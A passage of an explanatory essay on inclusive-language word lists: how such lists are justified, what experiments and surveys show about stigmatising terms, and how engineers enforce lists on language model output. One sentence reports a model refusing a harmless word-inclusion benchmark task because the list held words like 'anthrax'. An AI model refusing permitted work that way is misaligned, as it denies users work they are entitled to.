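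The linguist Deborah Cameron's *Verbal Hygiene* (1995) is about the wider habit of trying to clean up other people's language, which includes defending traditional grammar and campaigning for plain English as well as writing guidelines against sexist wording. Cameron sees judging language as a normal part of using it, so people who resist a new guideline are usually defending a standard of their own. In this view, the Daily Mail's rule on percentage symbols and a university's rule on "master" are examples of the same activity, although they differ in how many people object.

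Cameron also observed that once reformers offer an alternative, the traditional word is no longer simply the default. When "chairperson" became available, people who kept saying "chairman" began to look as if they had taken a position, whether or not they meant to. Bolinger (2015), in *The Pragmatics of Slurs*, similarly argues that slurs offend because a speaker who chooses one when a counterpart is available signals that they endorse it. So a guide can make a word more political by publishing a replacement for it, and afterwards neither word may be neutral.

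### Whether replacements pick up the old stigma

In a 1994 newspaper article, the psychologist Steven Pinker described a "euphemism treadmill". People replace a word for something they look down on, the new word takes on the same contempt, and they have to replace that one too. He argued that this happens because a new name does not change what people think of the thing it names.

The successive names of one American professional association fit this pattern. Its name referred to "idiotic and feeble-minded persons" when it began in 1876, to "mental deficiency" from 1933, to "mental retardation" from 1987, and to "intellectual and developmental disabilities" since 2007. The earlier terms were once respectable, and schoolchildren later used several of them as insults.

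"Colored" and "Negro" were also once ordinary words that African Americans used for themselves. Contempt may not be the only reason they fell out of favor. For "colored", Anderson and Lepore cite the history of its use combined with "reasons of self-determination", which suggests that African Americans partly chose to give it up. People may give up a word because they want to choose their own name, even if the old one has not become an insult.

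Other words have become less offensive. "Tory" and "limey" have lost most of their force as insults. Gay people reclaimed "gay" and, as Hom points out, deliberately let everyone else use it too. "Black" stayed in use despite Jackson's attempt to retire it. Some replacements have also worked, such as "firefighter", which has been in use for decades without becoming an insult. People who cite the treadmill tend to choose replacements that failed, which makes failure look more regular than it is.

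A replacement probably acquires the old word's stigma when people still look down on what it names and use the word mainly to single that out. On that assumption, terms for intellectual disability are at high risk and "allowlist" is at almost none, because people don't look down on lists of approved addresses. Replacing a high-risk word may still be worthwhile if the new one lasts twenty years. But a guide that covers such words needs regular revision, and an old copy left in a project's instruction file will still recommend terms after people have turned against them.

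### A technical term and a political pair

Replacing "whitelist" with "allowlist" is a simple case. It leaves every claim about the software unchanged. "Whitelist" does not praise or condemn the lists it names, and the objection to its colour metaphor concerns at most an association of the kind Stone (2025) describes in summarising earlier work with Lepore, one that grows out of a word's history and how audiences interpret it. A programmer who thinks the campaign against "whitelist" is silly might refuse to write "allowlist" as an objection to the campaign, but could not say that the new word misdescribes anything.

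"Illegal alien" and "undocumented immigrant" are much harder to exchange. Both usually refer to people who live in a country without legal permission, but they don't apply to all the same people. US immigration law defines an alien as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a national of the United States. Someone who overstays a student visa and plans to fly home next month is an alien, but hardly an immigrant. They may also have a passport and an expired visa, which makes "undocumented" a poor description. If Foster's account extends to political labels, the terms will differ in other ways too. For example, a person who complains about "illegal aliens" may not be thinking of a British backpacker whose visa has expired.

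The attitudes differ too. "Illegal" draws attention to the breach of the law, and critics say it condemns a person when it should describe an act. "Undocumented" makes the problem sound like missing paperwork, and people who favour strict enforcement say it hides the breach. Väyrynen's explanation of "chaste" fits both terms, because listeners know roughly what people who use each term tend to think. A guide that replaces either term with the other therefore removes one attitude and adds another. The idea of a prohibition doesn't settle the matter either, because the two sides disagree about whether anyone has successfully banned "illegal alien".

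A guide could replace both phrases with "people living in the country without legal permission". This is long, and some readers on each side will dislike its emphasis, but both sides could accept it as a statement of fact. Väyrynen's observation about refusals suggests a rough test for any replacement, which is whether people who disagree about the subject would all be willing to use it to describe the facts. "Undocumented immigrant" fails this test, while "German" passes because even someone who dislikes Germans will use it.

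The table sorts six entries by whether the replacement plausibly keeps the meaning or favors one side. The first, third, fourth and fifth come from guides by Oak, the University of Washington and Stanford.

| Entry | Does it describe the same things? | Does the replacement take a side? |
|---|---|---|
| "whitelist" to "allowlist" | Yes | No, although the decision to replace the word does |
| "Kraut" to "German" | Yes, unless Foster is right | No |
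| "kill the process" to "terminate the process" | Not always: Unix systems have separate "kill" and "terminate" signals | No |
| "disabled person" to "person with a disability" | Yes | Yes: it treats disability as separate from who someone is |
| "thug" to "suspect or criminal" | No | Yes: "criminal" asserts guilt |
| "illegal alien" to "undocumented immigrant" | Mostly | Yes: it plays down the breach of the law |

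The entry on disability is the easiest to misjudge, because person-first and identity-first wording describe exactly the same people. Supporters of person-first wording think it puts the person before the condition. Many disabled people prefer identity-first wording because they regard disability as part of who they are, or as something society does to them. Requiring either form for everyone overrules some of the people being described. To avoid that, a list's author has to add, as Stanford's did, that a person's own wishes come first.

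## What experiments and surveys can settle about a disputed word

Experiments and surveys can support an entry in a word list, but they usually justify a weaker rule than the one the entry gives. An experiment might show that a word makes readers judge people more harshly, or a survey might show that the people it describes dislike it. Researchers have produced both kinds of evidence for several words that guides commonly list, and some of it is good. Someone who writes a list can cite such evidence to answer the charge of bias, because it makes the entry seem to rest on facts rather than on its author's values.

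### "Substance abuser" and medical notes

In *Does it matter how we refer to individuals with substance-related conditions?*, Kelly and Westerhoff (2010) gave 516 clinicians at two mental health conferences a short description of a man with a drug or alcohol problem. Each clinician read one of two versions, assigned at random, which described him either as "a substance abuser" or as having "a substance use disorder". Those who read "substance abuser" agreed more strongly that he was to blame and should be punished. The two groups did not differ on whether he was a threat to others or needed treatment. In *The value of person-first language in forensic mental health services*, Tomlin, Mitisheva and colleagues (2026) described the effects found in such research on addiction terms as small to medium.

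*The real stigma of substance use disorders*, from the Recovery Research Institute, reports that a companion survey of 314 people found differences on every measure, most of them large. But the survey described the two people side by side, gave no information about them except the labels, and asked which was more likely to be violent, to deserve blame and so on, so respondents were almost bound to find a difference. The institute, whose own researchers took part in the work, concludes that the words affect trained clinicians less than they affect other people. The two studies' designs differ too much to support that conclusion, and half of the survey's respondents worked in healthcare.

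A later experiment makes it harder to choose a replacement. In *A US national randomized study to guide how best to reduce stigma*, Kelly, Greene and Abry tested six terms for a patient's opioid problem, including "disease", "disorder" and "problem", on 3,635 American adults. The participants rated how far the patient was to blame, whether recovery was possible, how dangerous the patient was, and whether to exclude the patient from some social settings. They blamed the patient less when the problem was called "a chronically relapsing brain disease". But according to the HMP Global Learning Network, Kelly said that terms which reduced some types of stigma increased others. An author therefore can't use the experiment to pick the least stigmatising term without first deciding which type of stigma matters most.

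Wording in medical records may also affect treatment. At a large city teaching hospital, researchers gave 413 medical students and junior doctors one of two notes with the same medical facts about an imaginary 28-year-old man in severe pain from sickle cell disease. Readers of the stigmatising note had a worse attitude towards him, scoring 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, against 25.1 for the neutral note. Junior doctors who read it also chose weaker pain treatment, at 4.7 against 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7. Only 54% of the people invited took part, and the study didn't test how they treated real patients.

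This is some of the most worrying evidence about wording, but it isn't evidence for any single entry in a word list. The notes differed in about 20 ways. Some were substitutions that a list could make, such as "opioid" for "narcotic", or "not tolerating" for "refuses" in describing how the patient responded to an oxygen mask. Others were details that the neutral note left out, such as the patient spending time with friends outside a McDonald's. The experiment shows that these changes together made a difference, but changing "narcotic" alone might do nothing.

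Researchers also have to decide which words count as stigmatising before they can measure how common they are. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* reports such language in 2.5% of hospital admission notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found it in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes, depending on the type of note. The records differed, but the definitions probably explain much of the gap, because the lower figure comes from a short list of well-documented terms for three conditions.

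### Whether masculine nouns bring men to mind

In German, the masculine plural "Doktoren" can mean male doctors or doctors in general. Critics of this general use, called the generic masculine, say it makes people think of men. Writers can avoid it by naming both sexes ("Doktorinnen und Doktoren") or by putting a capital I or an asterisk in the middle of the word ("DoktorInnen", "Doktor*innen").

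In 2001 Stahlberg, Sczesny and Braun asked 90 people to name celebrities in categories such as politicians and singers, and varied the form of the noun. People named more women when the noun explicitly included them. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect, but with so few participants the true figure could plausibly have been from 0.14 to 1.04. *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment in twelve laboratories with 2,697 people and confirmed the effect. Participants' political views made no large difference to it.

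Research in French supports the same conclusion. *Neutral is not fair enough* describes an experiment by Brauer and Landry in which people suggested nearly three times as many women for prime minister when the question used both the masculine and the feminine word for "candidate".

The German replication also tested neutralised wording, and people named more women after forms that explicitly included women than after masculine or neutralised ones. This is a problem for a guide based on the assumption that a neutral word is enough. English may be different, because most of its job titles have no gender. *Beyond She and He*, a review of research on pronouns, reports that both "he or she" and neutral pronouns help to reduce the bias that masculine forms cause. An entry that replaces "he" with "they" therefore has reasonable support, but the same strategy may not work equally well in every language.

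Some linguists object to this line of research. Trutkowski and Weiß argue that the associations it measures are private and have nothing to do with what a word means. They also suggest that some results come from grammatical mismatches between sentences, but this is unlikely to explain the results of the celebrity task, in which people simply produce names. They may be right about meaning, but an employer writing a job advertisement still has reason to care about what readers think of.

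Hetjens and Hartmann (2024), in *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings*, studied how people used StepStone, a German recruitment site. Some kinds of gender-sensitive job title were associated with a higher share of views by women, most strongly titles that included the feminine ending "-in". This correlation may partly reflect which jobs and employers use such titles. It is still useful because it comes from people using a job site, which is very different from naming celebrities in a psychology experiment.

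### When the recommended wording does not help

Person-first wording has had mixed results. Schumann and Zohny (2025) tested it for describing two groups in *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?*, a registered report, meaning that the researchers committed to their methods in advance. In their main analysis, 522 people in the UK rated "violent criminals", "people who have committed a violent crime", "the physically disabled", "people with a physical disability" or, for comparison, "most people".

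For violent crime, person-first wording helped a little. On five-point scales, negative stereotypes fell from 3.88 to 3.49, and feelings such as fear and disgust fell from 4.25 to 3.86. Participants were also somewhat more willing to work with or live near the group. For physical disability, the recommended wording improved none of the five measures. Positive stereotypes fell from 3.79 to 3.49, and participants saw the group as slightly less human. The last result is weak because its p-value of 0.029 is above the 0.01 threshold that Schumann and Zohny had used in planning a study with five outcomes.

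One possible reason is that participants already thought more highly of disabled people than of "most people", which left little room for improvement. Another is that person-first wording may signal that a characteristic is shameful, as some critics had already argued. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

Misremembered wording was also a practical problem in Schumann and Zohny's study. Of the 136 people who read "people who have committed a violent crime", 47 remembered it as "violent criminals". The researchers excluded everyone who misremembered, as planned, but this removed far more people from some groups than from others. The results were largely the same when they put most of the excluded people back.

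This evidence does not settle Oak's entry on "disabled person", because Schumann and Zohny tested "the physically disabled", which drops the word "person" or "people". Someone who prefers to be called a disabled person could dislike "the physically disabled" as much as anyone.

Earlier research by St. Louis, which Schumann and Zohny summarise, was also disappointing. Person-first wording improved impressions for only two of twelve pairs of terms, those for leprosy and psychosis. "Leper" and "psychotic" are unusually harsh words, so these results are weak evidence about milder ones. Together, the experiments support testing person-first wording one term at a time rather than adopting a general rule.

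### What autistic people prefer

Researchers use surveys to ask a simpler question, which is what people want to be called. In a survey of the UK autism community that Kenny and colleagues published in 2016, 61% of autistic adults endorsed the word "autistic", compared with 52% of family members and friends and 51% of parents, according to *Linking knowledge and attitudes*. A guide that follows the majority in each group will still use a word that a large minority did not endorse.

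Later work suggests that the choice between person-first and identity-first wording is too crude. Bury and colleagues asked autistic adults in Australia about several terms. Respondents liked "autistic", "autistic person" and "person on the autism spectrum" about equally, and all three more than "person with autism" or "person with autism spectrum disorder". "Person on the autism spectrum" is also person-first, so word order alone probably doesn't explain the preference. A word-list entry that bans either pattern would rule out a well-liked term.

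Preferences also vary by country. *Autism‐related language preferences of English‐speaking individuals across the globe* compared six countries and found that answers from the UK differed most from the rest, although people had often treated British preferences as universal. Support for "autism spectrum condition" ranged from 20.0% to 49.1%, while "autism" had at least 91% support in every country. A guide's author could use these results to look for terms that few people reject, which may be a better aim than finding the most popular one.

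### "Latinx"

"Latinx" is a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino" and "Latina". *Latinx Awareness Has Doubled Among U.S. Hispanics Since 2019* (Noe-Bustamante, Martinez and Lopez, 2024) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,078 Hispanic adults, only 4% of whom used the term for themselves. Of those who had heard of it, 75% said people should not use it for the whole Hispanic or Latino population. That was up from 65% in 2019, according to the Latin Times' *Awareness for the term "Latinx" has doubled since 2019*, so the word has not become more popular as more people have heard of it.

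In October 2025, Pew Research Center asked another 4,923 Hispanic adults which term they preferred for the group. *U.S. Hispanics Are Divided on Whether Their Identity Helps or Hurts Them* reports that 54% chose "Hispanic", 30% "Latino", 1% "Latinx" and 1% "Latine", while 14% had no preference. Among people of South American origin, however, 53% preferred "Latino".

These figures count against both university lists that disagreed about the word. Stanford's replaced the most popular term with one of the two least popular, and the list Queens College publishes recommends the other, "Latine".

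However, the surveys do not refute the case for "Latinx". Its supporters want a word that includes people who are neither men nor women. These people are a small part of the Hispanic population, so a survey of the whole population would show little support even if every one of these people wanted the word. Someone who thinks their wishes should come first can accept all of Pew's figures and still recommend "Latinx".

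A more practical objection is that politicians who say "Latinx" lose Hispanic votes. In a 2021 poll of 800 Hispanic voters, 30% said they would be less likely to support a politician who used the word, 15% said more likely, and 49% said it made no difference. The poll became known for finding that the word bothered or offended 40% of respondents. The California-Mexico Studies Center's *Why are we using a word that is preferred by only 2%* reports that this 40% includes 9% who called it a small annoyance, and that 57% were not bothered at all. People are also poor judges of what would change their vote, so experiments are more informative than polls.

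In *The X Factor*, D'Urso and Roman (2024) ran seven experiments on the political effects of the label "Latinx". Democrats who used it lost support among Latinos who might otherwise have backed them but who resisted including LGBTQ+ people in Latino identity. Roman told CommonWealth Beacon that concern for the Spanish language did not explain the backlash. D'Urso and Roman also found that Hispanic voters with negative views of LGBTQ people moved further towards Donald Trump between 2016 and 2020 in places where people searched for the word more often. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because those places may differ in other ways.

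Reich and Long (2024), in *Could Opposition to Gender-Neutral Language Become a Wedge Issue?*, are more doubtful about the political effects. They surveyed 1,333 Americans of all backgrounds and explained to a randomly chosen half that "Latinx" is gender-neutral. The explanation raised support from 19.4% to 23.8% and opposition from 19.4% to 33%, so explaining the reason for an entry can turn more people against it. Yet Democrats and Hispanic respondents who opposed the word did not think worse of President Biden because of it.

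The two findings are compatible. D'Urso and Roman tested how people react to a politician who uses the word, while Reich and Long looked at whether people who dislike the word also dislike Biden. "Latinx" probably loses Democrats some votes among a particular group, without changing which party most Hispanic voters support.

### From an effect to a recommendation

Suppose the evidence for an entry is as good as anyone could want. The author still has to get from "this word has this effect" to "avoid this word". For "substance abuser", the full argument would go something like this:

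1. Clinicians who read "substance abuser" are more inclined to punish than those who read "having a substance use disorder".
2. It is bad for clinicians to be more inclined to punish.
3. Preventing this matters more than anything the new wording costs in length, clarity or familiarity.
4. If the people described disagree about the wording, the author has given the right weight to each side.

Only the first step is an experimental result. The second needs to be stated, even if it seems obvious, because the experiment compared the blame clinicians assigned under two terms and did not test how much blame is correct. Someone who thinks people are partly responsible for their drug use could accept the result and conclude that "disorder" makes clinicians too lenient.

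The drawbacks in the third step are partly a matter of fact. For example, researchers can measure whether the asterisk in German nouns makes a text harder to read, though they disagree about whether it does. How much difficulty is worth accepting for a given benefit can't be measured. In a randomised study of 668 people, Tomlin and colleagues found that calling someone a "person working towards recovery using forensic mental health services" made the public less inclined to keep their distance than "forensic mental health patient" did. But the new phrase is nine words long instead of four, and Tomlin and colleagues acknowledge that person-first wording could hide the fact that these patients are treated against their will.

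The fourth step is difficult when members of a group disagree, as autistic people do. An author could follow the majority, give priority to the people whom the usual term leaves out, or let each person choose. Letting each person choose works well when a writer is describing one person who has stated a preference, but it doesn't help with a leaflet for autistic people in general. An author whose list gives a model one replacement for every case has already chosen for everyone.

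A defender of evidence-based lists can reply that nearly everyone accepts some of these premises. This reply works well for some entries. Almost nobody thinks a patient's pain treatment should depend on whether a note mentions McDonald's. Two doctors with the same medical facts should reach roughly the same decision, whatever they think about politics or language. The table gives a rough judgement of how well the reply works for other changes of wording.

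| Change of wording | Value judgement that the evidence leaves open | Do nearly all people share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stigmatising to neutral medical notes | Insinuations about a patient should not affect pain treatment | Yes |
| "substance abuser" to "having a substance use disorder" | Clinicians should be less inclined to punish | Probably most clinicians, but not everyone |
| Masculine to paired job titles in German | Readers should think of women as well as men | Mostly for job advertisements, less so for all writing |
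| "violent criminals" to "people who have committed a violent crime" | Readers should feel less hostile to this group | No |
| "person with autism" to "autistic person" | The majority's preference should decide for the whole group | No |
| "Hispanic" to "Latinx" | Including non-binary people matters more than the majority's preference | No |

Schumann and Zohny are unusually open about their premises on violent crime. They assume that recognising everyone's dignity and preventing unjust discrimination are uncontroversial goals, but accept that some readers will think person-first wording excuses violence. They answer that less stigma may help former offenders reintegrate and so reduce reoffending. Nearly everyone wants less reoffending, so this argument would be persuasive if changing the wording did reduce crime. But their experiment measured attitudes straight after people read the words,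 so it can't show whether the wording affects reoffending.

People can also share a goal and disagree about which words serve it. *Effect of Exposure to Visual Campaigns and Narrative Vignettes on Addiction Stigma* reports a randomised trial with health professionals in which about 74% of the control group were willing to sign a pledge to use non-stigmatising language. Yet 81% of the control group considered "substance abuse" an appropriate term in a clinic, and 46% thought the same of "addict". Approval of each term was about 23 percentage points lower among professionals who had seen both a campaign against such words and a patient's story. A survey of which words people find acceptable therefore partly measures how well earlier campaigns have worked.

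## How a word list is made to control a model's output

Engineers can apply a word list at six points, from the finished answer back to the model's training text. A program that swaps words in finished text follows every entry exactly, even where the result is absurd. The other methods can avoid some of these mistakes, but they require a person or a model to make judgements that the list's author never wrote down.

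| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What tends to break | Who makes the remaining judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find-and-replace | Finished text and the list | The same text with the listed words swapped | Names, quotations, grammar | The person who writes the matching rules |
| Instruction in the prompt | The list, ahead of the user's request | New text that mostly follows the list | Lapses, and similar words that nobody listed | The model |
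| Lower probability | A number for each piece of a listed word | New text that rarely contains the word | Other words that share those pieces | The engineer who sets the numbers, and the model, which picks another word |
| Second model | A draft and the list | An edited draft or a grade | Wording that the list never mentioned | The editing or grading model |
| Training on preferred answers | Pairs of better and worse answers | A model with different habits | Quality and variety of writing | Annotators, or a program that picks the better answers |
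| Filtering training data | A large collection of text and the list | A smaller collection | Harmless pages that contain a listed word | The developer who chooses the list and decides how much text to remove |

### Swapping words in finished text

Suppose a software team takes four entries in the style of Keith Oak's guide. "Master" becomes "primary", "blacklist" becomes "denylist", "sanity check" becomes "validation check" and "manpower" becomes "staff". A program looks for these as whole words, ignores capital letters, and makes the swap wherever it finds one. The team runs it on this invented passage:

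> Priya has a master's degree in film history and wrote a thesis on the Hollywood blacklist. Priya now looks after our servers. Each release needs a sanity check on the master database and another sanity check on the blacklist of spam addresses. Last week the filter blacklisted a supplier, who wrote to us: "Your blacklist is ruining my business." Comparing every record with the master copy would take more manpower than we have, so Priya is reading *The Master Algorithm* for ideas.

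The program finds ten matches and changes them all.

| Original | After the change | Right or wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| master's degree | primary's degree | Wrong |
| the Hollywood blacklist | the Hollywood denylist | Wrong: this is the name of a historical episode |
| sanity check (twice) | validation check | Right, both times |
| master database | primary database | Right |
| blacklist of spam addresses | denylist of spam addresses | Right |
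| "Your blacklist is ruining my business" | "Your denylist is ruining my business" | Wrong: these are the supplier's own words |
| master copy | primary copy | Right |
| manpower | staff | Right |
| *The Master Algorithm* | *The Primary Algorithm* | Wrong: this is the title of a real book |

Six changes are right and four are wrong, so precision, the share of changes that are right, is 60%. The program also missed "blacklisted" because it matched only whole words, so recall, the share of necessary changes that it made, is 6 out of 7, or 86%. Matching parts of words would catch "blacklisted", but in another text it would turn "mastered" into "primaryed".

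Even this count involves a judgement. A master copy is an original from which people make copies, so an author who objects only to the pairing of "master" and "slave" would keep "master copy". Precision is 50% by that author's standard.

The team could write exceptions, such as skipping "master's degree" and anything in quotation marks. But the program would then skip a button label that a manual puts in quotation marks, and the team may well want to change that label. The team has to foresee such cases when it writes the exceptions.

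A word list is easier to apply in English than in German. *Inclusify* (Pomerenke, 2022) describes an English tool that only checks text against a fixed list, which works because English nouns have few forms. In German, changing "Professor" to "Professorin" can also mean changing the article, the adjective and a later pronoun. Pomerenke built a German system that combines a word list with grammatical processing. It found 89% of the masculine nouns it should have flagged, and 82% of its flags were correct. Its top five suggestions included the wording real writers had used in only 44% of cases, so choosing a replacement was much harder than spotting the word.

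### Putting the list in the prompt

The team could instead give the four entries to a model and tell it to use context. A capable model would probably leave the degree, the Hollywood blacklist, the supplier's complaint and the book title alone, and change "blacklisted". If it also changed everything else, precision and recall would both be 100% by the first count.

None of those exceptions is in the list, so the model has to supply them from what it learned in training. It also has to decide whether to change "master copy". "Master database" could be the exact name that staff see on their screens, in which case changing it would confuse them, but the passage doesn't show whether it is. The model's results are better than the find-and-replace program's, but they depend on the model's judgement and not only on the list. Anyone with the four entries could predict everything the program does,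 including "primary's degree", but not what the model will do with "master copy".

A Copilot instruction file works this way. GitHub's warning about large and varied projects also applies to instructions to answer in a particular style.

Models usually follow a single instruction to avoid a word. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 95% of the time when told to avoid certain keywords and 98% of the time when told to include some.

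Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, wrote 2,500 prompts with one obvious answer and told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use that answer, for example by asking for the capital of France while forbidding "Paris". The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when it was unlikely to use the word without the instruction, and in 44% when it was very likely to. In 27% of the prompts where the model broke the rule, the instruction had made the forbidden word more probable. This also happened in 13% of the prompts where the model obeyed, and Rana concludes that most failures happen because the instruction has too little effect.

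This is a small, older model. The test was also unusually harsh, because the forbidden word was the right answer and the model could reply with only one word. A word-substitution guide is easier to follow because it offers an alternative. But the pattern is still a concern, since many guides target a field's standard term, the word a model is most likely to produce.

Letting a model reason before it answers seems to help it avoid forbidden words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play the game Taboo in Italian, describing a word without using five related words. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b followed the rules in 72.2% of descriptions without reasoning and 97.4% with it. The remaining mistakes with reasoning were all related forms of forbidden words, like "blacklisted" in the passage about Priya.

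### Long lists of instructions

A real guide has far more than four entries. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called IFScale, in which a model writes a business report that must include up to 500 specified words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when the list had 500. With lists of 150 to 200 words, models were noticeably more likely to miss words near the end of the list.

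These results were out of date within a year. In May 2026 Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported that newer models included all 500 words. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 stayed at 99% on lists of up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half the words on a list of 2,000. Stanford's list had 161 entries, so length alone should no longer prevent a leading model from following a guide like it.

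Both tests measured how well models include required words, which may not predict how well they avoid banned ones. A model only has to include a required word once, but it has to avoid a banned word throughout the text. Arize also found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused the task when the list contained combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". A guide that spells out slurs might set off safety filters in a similar way.

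High scores for single instructions can also hide how often a model breaks at least one of them. Vasileva, in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 14 models up to 12 rules at a time and counted a text as a success only if it followed all of them. Models stopped succeeding reliably beyond five or six rules. Failing one rule had almost no effect on the chance of failing another, so the chance of following every rule is roughly the chances for each rule multiplied together. A model that follows each rule 98% of the time would follow 50 rules at once only 36% of the time (0.98^50). If it followed each rule 99.9% of the time, it would follow all 50 about 95% of the time.

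This calculation is too pessimistic for most word lists, because few entries come up in any one text. Vasileva also found that rules about individual words held up better than rules about how parts of a text relate to each other. But an organisation that wants no listed word anywhere in a long manual should expect some failures. Bloomberg Law plans to write a separate prompt for each of its 250 rules, so the model won't have to follow them all at once, but this requires running it many more times.

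Models can also follow a list without changing how they generally write. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of AI companions, banned nine expressions. These appeared in about 1% of the companions' utterances where the ban applied and 17.4% where it did not. But the companions kept using other sensory words at about twice the rate of the people they talked to. Similarly, a model that avoids "manpower" may still write "man-hours".

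The researchers also noticed that one set of outputs was strangely uniform and traced this to two example phrases in their prompt. The replacements in a guide could spread in the same way, so that the model writes "validation check" where it would otherwise have written "test".

### Lowering a word's probability

Language models write one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. OpenAI's *Class CompletionCreateParams.LogitBias* explains that developers can add a number between −100 and 100, called a bias, to a token's score before the model picks one. Adding a bias b multiplies the token's probability by e^b, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one again:

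```
p'(t) = p(t)e^(b_t) / Σ p(u)e^(b_u)
```

Here p(t) is the token's original probability, b_t is its bias, and the sum covers every possible token u. Suppose "blacklist" is a single token with a probability of 0.6, and an engineer gives it a bias of −5 and leaves all other tokens at 0. Since e^−5 is about 0.0067, the top of the fraction is 0.6 × 0.0067, or about 0.004. The bottom is 0.004 plus the other tokens' 0.4, or 0.404. The new probability is 0.004 / 0.404, or about 1%.

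All the other tokens become about two and a half times as likely. If "blocklist" started at 0.2 and "denylist" at 0.05, they rise to about 0.50 and 0.12. An engineer who wanted "denylist" will therefore get "blocklist" more often, because the bias removes a word but doesn't select its replacement. The engineer could add a positive bias for "denylist", but the word would then also become more likely where it doesn't belong. OpenAI advises trying a smaller value if the model starts to repeat a word too often.

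Many words are not single tokens. A capital letter or a space in front can change how a word splits, and a model can still produce a word with a bias of −100 by using a different sequence of tokens. If a model splits "blacklist" into "black" and "list", a ban on "black" would also stop it from writing "black coffee".

Candussio and colleagues ran into an extreme case of this when one of their Taboo cards banned the Italian exclamation "per la miseria", which contains the common words for "for" and "the". Their program blocked 2,171 tokens as a result, including one for "larghezza", which means "width".

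A program can avoid this problem by waiting until the model has written the whole banned phrase, then returning to the start of the phrase and making the model choose again. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for phrases AI models overuse, such as "voice barely above a whisper". The tool removed all 8,000 phrases on the longest list tested without lowering the quality of the writing. Banning the tokens directly reduced the quality score from 68 to 28 out of 100, although the grader was another AI model and the texts were all creative writing. The tool cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 phrases and by 96% with 8,000. A typical word-substitution guide has fewer entries, so it should slow a model much less.

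Paech and colleagues also offer a "soft ban", which allows a listed word if the model has no good alternative. In their example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "tapestry" a 99% probability of being the next word. The ban reduces this to about 1%, but the next candidate, "mural", has only 0.05%, so the tool allows "tapestry".

A soft ban would probably still allow "master's degree" and "Hollywood blacklist" because the model gives those words a high probability in context. But the model may give "slave" just as high a probability after "master" in an old database manual, where the list's author most wants a change. The soft ban uses a word's probability in place of a judgment about whether the word is acceptable.

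### A second model that edits or grades

An operator can also let one model write freely and have another check the draft against the list. The Bloomberg Law and Daily Mail tools check journalists' work in a similar way. The second model reads whole sentences, so it can recognise a book title, but it may also change things the list doesn't cover.

SmarterArticles' *Kindly Do the Needful* (2026) describes a study by Navneet, Chandra and Zhang in which models rewrote Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. Across 22,350 outputs, the models removed about 10% of the idioms, polite formulas and other features that mark where a writer comes from, with individual models ranging from 3.5% to 20.5%. The meaning mostly survived, so a check that compared only meaning could miss the change. The article is about requests to make text "more professional", and Oak's guide also includes a request for professional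 language. An editing model with that guide might therefore standardise a Nigerian programmer's English as well as replacing the listed words.

If the second model grades drafts instead of editing them, the operator can reject those that score badly. Counting listed words gives the same result every time, but a grade for "inclusive" writing depends on what the grading model treats as inclusive.

On 31 March 2022, well before today's chatbots, Google announced that Google Docs would automatically suggest "more inclusive words or phrases" and warn about potentially inappropriate ones (Google, 2022). The feature was on by default for the business customers who received it, according to Vice's *Google's AI-Powered 'Inclusive Warnings' Feature Is Very Broken* (2022).

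Google's feature soon attracted ridicule. Entrepreneur reports that it flagged "landlord" and "motherboard", and that Vice's testers got more warnings for Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech than for an interview with the Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke. This comparison shows that a count of flagged words reveals little about a text, since a racist can argue for segregation without using any listed word. On 25 April The Washington Times (2022) reported that Google was pausing the feature.

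Google told Vice that the suggestions came from models trained on millions of common phrases and sentences. If so, the "landlord" warning may not have come from a list entry that someone had written and could delete. Writers could ignore the warning, but a model that had learned to avoid "landlord" in its own text would do so without showing one.

### Training on preferred answers

A developer can train the model itself to follow the list. The usual method is to collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and train the model to make the better answer in each pair more likely. Annotators, whom the developer pays to compare answers, often choose the better one, but a program can also do this.

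Whenever Paech and colleagues' program found a listed phrase, it recorded the token that began the phrase and some alternatives that would have fitted. If a story began "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token was the overused name "Elara" and the preferred ones included "Nadia" and "Freya".

They then compared two ways of training on these pairs, using Google's Gemma 3 12B. A standard method, direct preference optimisation, removed 80 to 82% of the listed phrases but reduced the writing score from 68 to between 55 and 63 and made the vocabulary less varied. Their own method, which keeps the probabilities of all other tokens close to their original values, removed 83 to 92% of the phrases and left the score almost unchanged. On a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, it removed only 66%.

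Training a model to avoid listed phrases doesn't slow it down, but it still uses some of them. Developers also have to train it again to change an entry, which is a drawback for words whose acceptability changes. Paech and colleagues also warn that their method could suppress legitimate dialects or minority styles, and recommend that a person review any list before use.

Annotators who choose the better answers may not agree on what makes an answer better. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans use, to rate texts from the web. The three agreed well on whether a native speaker had written a text, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They scored only 0.19 on whether the text was appropriate for a model to produce, and −0.02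 on whether it was stereotypical or harmful. All three knew the dialect, so they probably disagreed about values. A model trained on their combined ratings would learn a compromise that perhaps none of them holds.

### Filtering the training data

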